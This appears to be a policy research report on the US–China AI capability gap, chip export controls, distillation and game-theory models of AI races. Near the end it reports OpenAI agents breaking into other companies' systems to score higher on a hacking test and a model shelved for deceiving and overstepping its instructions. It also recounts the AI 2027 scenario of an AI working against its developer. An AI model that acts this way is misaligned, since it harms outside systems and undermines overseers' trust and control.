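OpenAI and Anthropic also held third and fourth place. The best Chinese model ranked no higher than seventh and scored no more than 10.1 percent, about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's score, even though Alibaba and Moonshot had both released new models that month. The difference in ability may be larger, because safety filters blocked the leading US models from some of the hacking and biology tasks. SemiAnalysis only launched GDPx on November 1, so the results show a wide gap on very hard work but not whether it had been growing.

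### Which skills came closer

The table compares Chinese and US models by skill, using CAISI's three evaluations between November 2025 and July 2026. Each cell gives the Chinese model's score, then the best score of any US model that CAISI tested alongside it. The table leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made available to the general public. The 2025 scores come from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

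| Skill (test) | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 84 / 92 | 97 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 84 / 87 | 90 / 96 | 91 / 96 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 56 / 67 | 74 / 81 | 75 / 87 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | Not tested | 44 / 78 | 42 / 78 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | Not tested | 32 / 71 | 39 / 71 |

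Mathematics is the only area where the gap has clearly narrowed since November, from eight points to one. This is partly because the test consists of advanced high school problems that the best models now solve almost perfectly. K3's weak result on FrontierMath suggests that a gap remained on harder problems. In hacking, GLM-5.2 narrowed the gap with the US models by seven points in two months but still solved little more than half as many puzzles as they did.

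In software, the size of the gap depends on the length of the task. In Z.ai's published results, GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a test of long coding tasks, just behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 75.1. On the harder SWE-Marathon, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Opus 4.8 scored 26. A company choosing a model to build a website could therefore find the best Chinese model as good as any American one, but a company that wanted an AI agent to carry out a large software project alone would still see a big difference.

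## Did the loosening cause the gap to change?

Licensed sales probably had almost no effect on the gap between Chinese and American models by mid-2026, because hardly any of the licensed chips had arrived. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about a month before the first reports of sizable H200 deliveries to China. It probably trained K3 on Blackwell chips, which BIS is not known to have licensed for China. Dropping the AI diffusion rule may have mattered more, because it removed limits on the foreign data centers where Chinese companies rented such chips.

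### Compared with what?

The effect of the loosening is the difference between the actual gap and the gap there would have been under other rules, so it depends on which rules one compares against.

| Compared with | What became easier | Chips that followed |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of January 2025 | Buying H200s | At most about 132,000 H200s by late October 2026 |
| The rules of late April 2025 | Buying H200s, H20s and AMD's MI308 | The same H200s, about 4,000 H20s in the first quarter of licensing, and $390 million of MI308s in late 2025 |
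| A fully enforced diffusion rule | Building large data centers in third countries | An unknown number of rented and smuggled chips |

The July 2025 decision to allow H20 sales to China under license loosened controls compared with late April 2025, when the license requirement had stopped those sales, but Beijing kept the decision from having much effect. It was not a loosening compared with January 2025, when Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a license, because Nvidia now needed one and had agreed to pay for it.

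Full enforcement of the diffusion rule would not have changed the treatment of direct sales to China, so its removal mostly affects places like Malaysia. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s there total about 1.3 billion TPP, well above the 790 million that the rule's basic cap would have allowed the whole country. The project might still have gone ahead, but its operator would have needed a special status from BIS, which required a security check.

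The fairest baseline for judging the administration's decisions is the policy it could have kept in early May 2025, when the H20 was restricted, the H200 was barred and the diffusion rule was about to take effect. Against that baseline, all the later changes count as loosening.

On Epoch AI's index, China was roughly as far behind the US in August 2026 as in May 2025. That doesn't prove the loosening had no effect. The US share of new computing power was rising, so China might have fallen further behind without extra chips from somewhere.

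### The timing of Kimi K3

Chinese labs cannot have used licensed H200s for the main training of K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. A large training run takes months, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on July 14, 2026, that H200 shipments had been trivial. Moonshot announced K3 two days later, and the other two models had already come out. Tom's Hardware reported the first sizable deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, on August 19.

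Claims that China was catching up also came before the chips arrived. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), published on July 22, said the US lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. By mid-September, the Chinese model K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis' ranking as US companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). By this measure, China was losing ground just after the H200s began to arrive. However, rankings change with each model release, while chip deliveries take much longer to affect them.

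The timing does not rule out help from chips that run models instead of training them. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data both need a lot of inference, which the H20 does well. Moonshot was interested enough in the H20 to publish code that lets it process prompts 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast, according to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026). But Chinese companies bought nearly all their H20s before the April 2025 restriction, so any help from those chips was not an effect of the loosening.

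AMD's MI308 is a better candidate. It is also suited to inference, and AMD's late-2025 sales to China came early enough to help with 2026 models. Even if Moonshot bought none, other companies could have used them to serve customers and kept their Nvidia chips for training.

Moonshot also had access to some H200s before August. 吕 reports that K3's technical report describes tests in which the model optimized code for H200s and for another supplier's chips. Moonshot could have rented those H200s abroad, bought them from a smuggler, or obtained a few under license. The tests needed far fewer chips than a training run.

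### Which chips trained the leading models?

Chinese developers have disclosed little about their newest hardware, but their models contain clues. Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers, which a chip generates from a starting value called a seed. Their pattern depends partly on the chip's number of processor cores, and faint traces of it survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue (November 2026), searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for matches to the published weights.

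| Developer | Last model matching Hopper | First model matching Blackwell | Blackwell chips needed (best estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 |

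The matches are very unlikely to be chance. In a search that large, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations above random variation), but the best evidence for each Blackwell model ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

The fingerprint identifies only the chip that generated the starting numbers. A company could in principle set up a model on one chip and train it on others, although it would have little reason to. The fingerprint also can't show where the chips were or how the company got them. The chip counts are much less certain than the matches, with a range of 1,000 to 8,000 for K3.

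Other evidence supports this for DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips, which fits the estimate for V4 Pro. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Blackwell GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he called this a breach of US export rules. Acquiring the servers without a license would break those rules, but renting chips in Thailand was mostly legal at the time.

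Several other developers apparently still trained on Hopper chips. Unemployment Labs found that the newest readable models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched that generation. The H800, H100 and H200 leave the same fingerprint, so the method could not distinguish a licensed H200 from an H800 bought in 2023. For models released before August 2026, the delivery dates make a licensed H200 very unlikely. For later models from Tencent or ByteDance, neither the dates nor the fingerprint would show whether licensed H200s were used.

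### Would the diffusion rule have stopped K3?

Suppose Moonshot trained K3 entirely on 3,000 rented Blackwell chips in Thailand. At 40,000 TPP each, the chips would total 120 million TPP, about 15 percent of the basic cap that the diffusion rule would have set for Thailand. That is more than four times what one buyer could have imported in a year without a license, so the data center's owner would have had to apply to BIS. The rule required BIS to presume approval below the cap. The cap would therefore not have stopped a project of this size, though BIS could have asked who the customers were and refused the license.

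The rule's control on model weights probably wouldn't have applied either. If 3,000 chips each ran at 35 percent of 5,000 trillion operations per second for 90 days, they would perform

3,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^25 operations

This is less than half the rule's threshold of 10^26, and the rule exempted open-weight models like K3 anyway.

The rule would have been a bigger obstacle to projects like ByteDance's. It might also have reduced smuggling through Southeast Asia, which could have affected Moonshot if the company did acquire servers of its own.

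### Distillation

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of collecting billions of tokens of output from American models to train their own, a practice known as distillation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. According to the advisory, the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks, and shared premium subscriptions among teams to save money.

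According to the advisory, distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper, but the advisory contains no estimate of how much. Some of its details are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 for R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 after May, so this must have happened within the seven weeks before K3's announcement. By then, the main training run was probably over or nearly over. Fable 5's answers could have improved K3's coding and reasoning in the final stage of training, but they cannot account for all of K3's abilities.

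Distillation can save a lot of computing power and help developers follow the leaders closely, but it is a poor way to overtake them. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, expanded them into 10,750 Chinese and English training examples, and used these to improve one of Alibaba's models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes this and other cases from more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to companies short of chips because they could use one expensive query many times. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

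A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the US government would rather blame theft than its own chip policy and Chinese engineers want credit for their work. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

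Neither explanation gives licensed chips a role. By the agencies' account, distillation began in late 2024 at the latest, months before the loosening.

### Better methods and Chinese chips

By Moonshot's own figures, K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. It uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so each training step needs far less arithmetic than the model's total size suggests. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes the model's success to months of work on its design and training, which Moonshot's chief executive had described at an Nvidia conference in March.

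Such gains narrow the gap only if they exceed those of US developers over the same period. The controls may also have partly caused the Chinese gains. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that restrictions made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and that developers responded with models that need less computing power. If so, looser controls could have weakened the incentive to economize, but too few chips were licensed to have that effect.

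Domestic chips contributed mostly through inference. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend chips supported K3 almost as soon as Moonshot released the weights. But Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, found that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only one notable developer, Z.ai, had documented training on Ascend. Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialized AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the model.

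### How short of computing power were Chinese developers?

Three days after announcing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions and said it was short of computing power. The shortage was probably real. Although companies sometimes exaggerate shortages, Moonshot was turning away paying customers just when interest in its product was highest.

Moonshot may also have been paying very high prices. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing records for a deal, signed in August, under which Moonshot would rent 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang for about $65 million, roughly 350 percent more than the going rate in the US. At eight chips per server, that is 256 chips, around a tenth of what K3 probably needed. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no relationship with the servers' owner.

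DeepSeek seems to have been in a similar position. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the company "cannot buy the compute it needs", and they see this as one reason it has worked so closely with Huawei.

These shortages suggest that more licensed chips would have helped, but they don't show how much. Research on this question has mostly measured hardware. For example, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) examines the gaps in chip performance that export denials could create, but not the resulting gaps between models.

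A rough conversion into time is possible. The computing power behind leading training runs has grown 4.2 times a year, so a developer whose computing power rises by a fraction x gains about as much as the leaders do in

12 × ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(4.2) months

Nvidia's best quarter of licensed sales added 2 to 3 percent to China's computing power, or about a week of progress. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would add 15 to 18 percent, or five to six weeks. By the same formula, a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency equals almost eight months, before subtracting whatever US developers gained.

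The formula assumes that capability follows computing power and that every Chinese developer gets an equal boost, but the chips go to a few companies. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer of 2026. That many H200s have 1.3 to 2 times the processing performance of the cluster that probably trained K3. Licensed chips could therefore matter a great deal to one developer even though they barely changed China's total computing power.

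### What the licensed chips could still do

New chips take months to produce a new model. A company has to install them, run smaller experiments, train the model, and then do reinforcement learning and testing. Unemployment Labs estimates that training takes two to three months for models of this size. If installation takes a month and reinforcement learning and testing take another, chips that arrived in early August could produce a new model in December 2026 or January 2027 at the earliest. Nvidia made most of its licensed sales in the quarter to October, so models trained on those chips are more likely to appear in the first half of 2027. The chips could help sooner with inference or with improving an existing model.

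The remote-access rule of November 2026 could make licensed H200s more valuable, because a developer that loses its rented Blackwells could use H200s instead if Beijing let it import them. A cluster like K3's has at least six times the TPP that a foreign data center may now provide to Chinese companies without a license. Moonshot had been looking for more Blackwell chips to train Kimi K4, a much larger model, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). In the week BIS announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

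New restrictions can't remove the models Chinese developers have already built. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

Huawei's chips may also reduce the need for H200s. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Licensed H200s will add less to what Chinese developers can do if that works, but the H200s in Hong Kong will be much more useful to DeepSeek if it runs into the same problems as in 2025.

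## How does the size of a lead affect the risks developers take?

In the simplest model of an AI race, a bigger lead makes the leader more careful, because it can trade some speed for safety and still finish first. This holds for the leader in most later models, but in some of them a follower takes bigger gambles when it is behind than when it is level. A narrower gap can therefore make a race more or less dangerous, depending mainly on how much the follower would mind losing and whether a gamble could win it the race.

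These models come from game theory, which works out what each side would rationally do given what the other does. Their numbers illustrate the reasoning but are weak evidence of how large the real danger is.

### Trading speed for safety

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team starts with a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

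A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's system is safe with probability s, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
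- It can win by cutting its own safety. It has to make up the whole lead, so its safety must be just below s − D, and winning is worth almost s − D.

The follower accepts defeat as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D ÷ e

The leader wants as much safety as it can get without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. The follower's expected payoff if it loses is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To win, it would have to cut its safety below 0.3, so it gains nothing by trying. If the lead halves to 0.15, the leader's safety halves to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. A lead of 0.5 or more would let the leader take every precaution.

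Doubling the enmity does as much harm as halving the lead. The formula uses the follower's enmity, so even a leader with no hostility toward its rival has to cut corners if the rival is close and desperate to win.

### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They assumed that nature draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

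| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both cases, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race or only add risk when they would have won anyway.

Full knowledge is the most dangerous in the first case but not in the second. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams also take risks if their capabilities are close. At high µ, close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

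### When luck helps decide the race

In the basic model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their version, a state whose score is higher by k wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × k))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.3 gives a 57 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and 95 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D ÷ e, its value in the original model.

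When luck matters a lot, giving up safety improves a developer's chance of winning only slightly, so both sides stay careful even if they are close. A short lead is most dangerous when a little extra speed decides who wins.

Luck also changes how information affects risk. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, partly because a weak follower has little reason to gamble when it can see how far behind it is.

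Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the US had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Their example of the danger of openness is the space race, in which the US sped up its satellite program after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik. The researchers chose both cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

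AI falls between the two. Rivals can test each other's public models within days, but they can only guess at the unreleased ones.

Every race in the model becomes more dangerous if the loser's system can also cause a disaster, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them. This assumption is more realistic, since a company that comes second in AI still releases its system.

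### When the follower gambles

The basic model leaves out time, so a follower can't wait until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn as the race goes on. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster, until a state fully masters the technology.

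A simplified example shows when a follower would gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing and losing. As in the paper, winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e.

- With enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth −0.3 and gambling is worth −0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.35, so the follower waits.
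- With enmity of 0.9, waiting is worth −0.9 and gambling −0.65, so the follower gambles.
- If enmity is 0.9 but the chance of winning is only 1 percent, gambling is worth −0.91, so the follower waits again.

The most dangerous follower is therefore hostile and behind, but still capable enough to win with a crude system. In the full model of Stafford and colleagues, the shared risk falls if such a follower catches up, because it can then compete using a system it understands better. If the follower is only moderately hostile, or too weak to win by gambling, it holds back while it is behind, and the risk rises when it draws level.

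A distant follower can thus be safer than a close one, because it may not care enough about losing or may have no realistic chance of winning. Helping a hostile follower catch up could reduce risk if it was already about to gamble, but would increase risk if it had been too weak to try.

### When the leader stops and the follower doesn't

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. They assume that a system built by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but gives a racing rival a better chance of winning.

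The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology. The lead of 0.3 gives the leader an 82 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. The cost of catastrophe is in multiples of the value of a safe win.

| Cost of catastrophe | No lead | Lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
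| 2 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

Where the table gives two outcomes, each country would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and race if it didn't. Closing the gap makes things worse in the first row, because the leader starts racing too. In the second row, it makes a joint pause possible but could equally lead both to race. In the third, it puts at risk a pause that the lead had ensured.

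The model treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once, which doesn't fit a US president who faces elections or companies that have their own plans. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though the formulas also show conditions under which a ban would fail.

Countries might also strike a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one in which the follower agrees not to develop one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, such a deal can hold only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small.

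### Rivals that can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of that knowledge.

If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster, but a disaster could end them. Suppose profits grow 6 percent a year if both race and 3 percent if both keep pace with safety. Both firms then do better by keeping pace if racing carries more than about a 3 percent yearly risk of disaster.

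Even then, each firm might race for fear that the other will. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, permanent racing is no longer a rational outcome.

In the restrained outcome, a firm that is ahead advances to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The follower develops at full speed throughout. Its speed adds no danger as long as it stays behind, because only the most advanced system creates risk in this model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a follower can cause a disaster with a weaker system.

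Fudenberg and Koh also differ from *Racing to the Precipice* in finding that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide new capabilities for a time, one can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose once and can't respond to what they learn, so more information can only lead them to cut corners. When firms can respond, they can also use information to check that a rival is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits AI companies better on this point, because those companies make new decisions every few weeks.

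### An experiment with real people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

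Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

This is only modest support for the idea that those who are behind take more risks. The experiment's planned tests found that neither higher risk nor a player's general attitude to risk had a significant effect on behavior. Race position was analyzed only afterward, and being ahead had a statistically significant effect in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hurt both sides.

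### Several American companies are in the race

The leader's nearest rival is often another American company. On the GDPx test in November 2026, for example, OpenAI came first and Anthropic second, both well ahead of any Chinese developer. In the basic model, if every company were equally hostile to every other, OpenAI's precautions would depend on its lead over Anthropic, so a Chinese company could close much of its gap with OpenAI without changing those precautions.

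However, enmity probably differs between rivals. The calculation for two teams extends to this case. Each rival i limits the leader's safety to Dᵢ ÷ eᵢ, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with enmity of 0.9. The American rival would limit the leader's safety to 0.5, but the Chinese rival would limit it to 0.33. If the Chinese gap narrowed to 0.2, the leader's safety would fall to 0.22. So the US–China gap matters most if Chinese developers, or their government, would mind an American victory much more than American companies mind losing to each other.

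More competitors also make a small lead more likely. In the basic model, the average gap between the top two teams is µ ÷ 3 with two teams and µ ÷ 6 with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms shift resources from safety to speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. A co-author explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

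In the same model, giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings the technology sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. When there are few competitors, they can use extra resources to do more safety work. This result doesn't settle the effect of selling chips only to the followers, because that would also change who is ahead.

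*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing laboratories with three that follow a common limit on research. The racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the limit, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the comparison is a result of the model.

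Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all laboratories, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, an agreement of this kind doesn't slow the race.

If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, however, none could get ahead by rushing, so they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a small lead is dangerous because a team can still win by going slightly faster. In practice, open-weight releases only partly remove that incentive, because they come after a delay and companies keep some research private.

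### Prizes, shared harm and useful safety work

The models also assume that one company eventually wins the race, but so far AI companies have kept overtaking each other. A company that is a few months behind can still earn money and catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain. In the basic model, a smaller prize means lower enmity. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.25, a lead of 0.15 would allow the same safety as a lead of 0.3 did before. But a developer that believes the first superintelligence will decide everything may cut corners on safety even if that belief is wrong.

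A catastrophe would also harm billions of people who have no part in the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in *Racing to the Precipice* a disaster affects all firms equally, but the model doesn't count anyone else's losses. The choice in the example that carries a 40 percent chance of disaster is best only for the leader, and everyone else might prefer a much slower race, however large the lead.

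The assumption that safety always costs speed is probably too strong. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, objected that AI systems may need some safety to work in the real world at all. If each unit of safety costs only a fraction f of a unit of speed, the leader can afford safety of

D ÷ (f × e)

In the model, halving how much safety work slows developers raises the leader's safety level as much as doubling its lead. With a lead of 0.15 and enmity of 0.5, either change would raise that level from 0.3 to 0.6.

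Making safety easier to achieve could also raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity of 0.3, both sides hold back their most powerful versions when each use carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, and always use them when the risk is below about 17 percent. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both sides to use those versions, and the overall chance of disaster would rise even though each use was safer. Safety work that makes a product more reliable could have this effect if it leads companies to release systems they would otherwise have held back but does little to prevent rare, severe failures.

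## Why might a large US lead make catastrophe less likely?

In most of the formal models, a leader can be more cautious when its lead is bigger. People who want the US to stay far ahead of China make the same argument about real AI companies. They add that a lead would make developers easier to coordinate, strengthen the US in negotiations and delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. The argument about caution is the most important of these, and events in 2026 support it only partly. American companies did slow down, but mainly because of trouble with their own AI models, and their closest rivals were also American.

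### Spending a lead on safety

The best-known version of this argument is in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the 2024 series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects progress to become extremely fast once AI systems take over AI research. The US might then need to pause development for six months to make sure it could control its systems, or move much of its computing power to safety research. It could do this and stay ahead if it had a two-year lead, but he writes that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

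Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that China could take a commanding military lead if it got millions of AI chips, and that the US should ban sales of the H20. Soon afterward, he added in an interview with ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider that if the US were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that time making its systems safe. He said the US could widen its lead by speeding up or by holding China back, but speeding up would leave less time to be careful. He also admitted that the plan "may be futile".

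*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, presents this choice as a story with two endings. A fictional American company finds signs that its most advanced AI is working against it, while a Chinese project is only months behind. In one ending, the company races on, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company shuts the system down and builds safer ones whose reasoning people can read. The US government keeps the company ahead during the slowdown by giving it most of the computing power of its American rivals. The scenario illustrates the plan but isn't evidence that it would work.

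The plan works only if the leader notices the danger, chooses to slow down, and solves the problem before someone else catches up. Slowing down is the most doubtful step, because a company can also use a lead to make more money or get further ahead.

### Did the leading companies slow down?

In mid-2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a hacking test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

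According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began monitoring its models much more closely, which took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's head of safety systems said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what it was asked to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The delay was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

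OpenAI might not have slowed down if a Chinese company had been right behind it. But the size of the US lead doesn't explain the timing, because the lead on Epoch AI's index was narrowing when OpenAI slowed down. The company said it was responding to the break-in and to signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. It was also under political pressure. TechSpot notes that about a week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies to slow down or face action in the Senate. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because few customers want an agent that deceives them.

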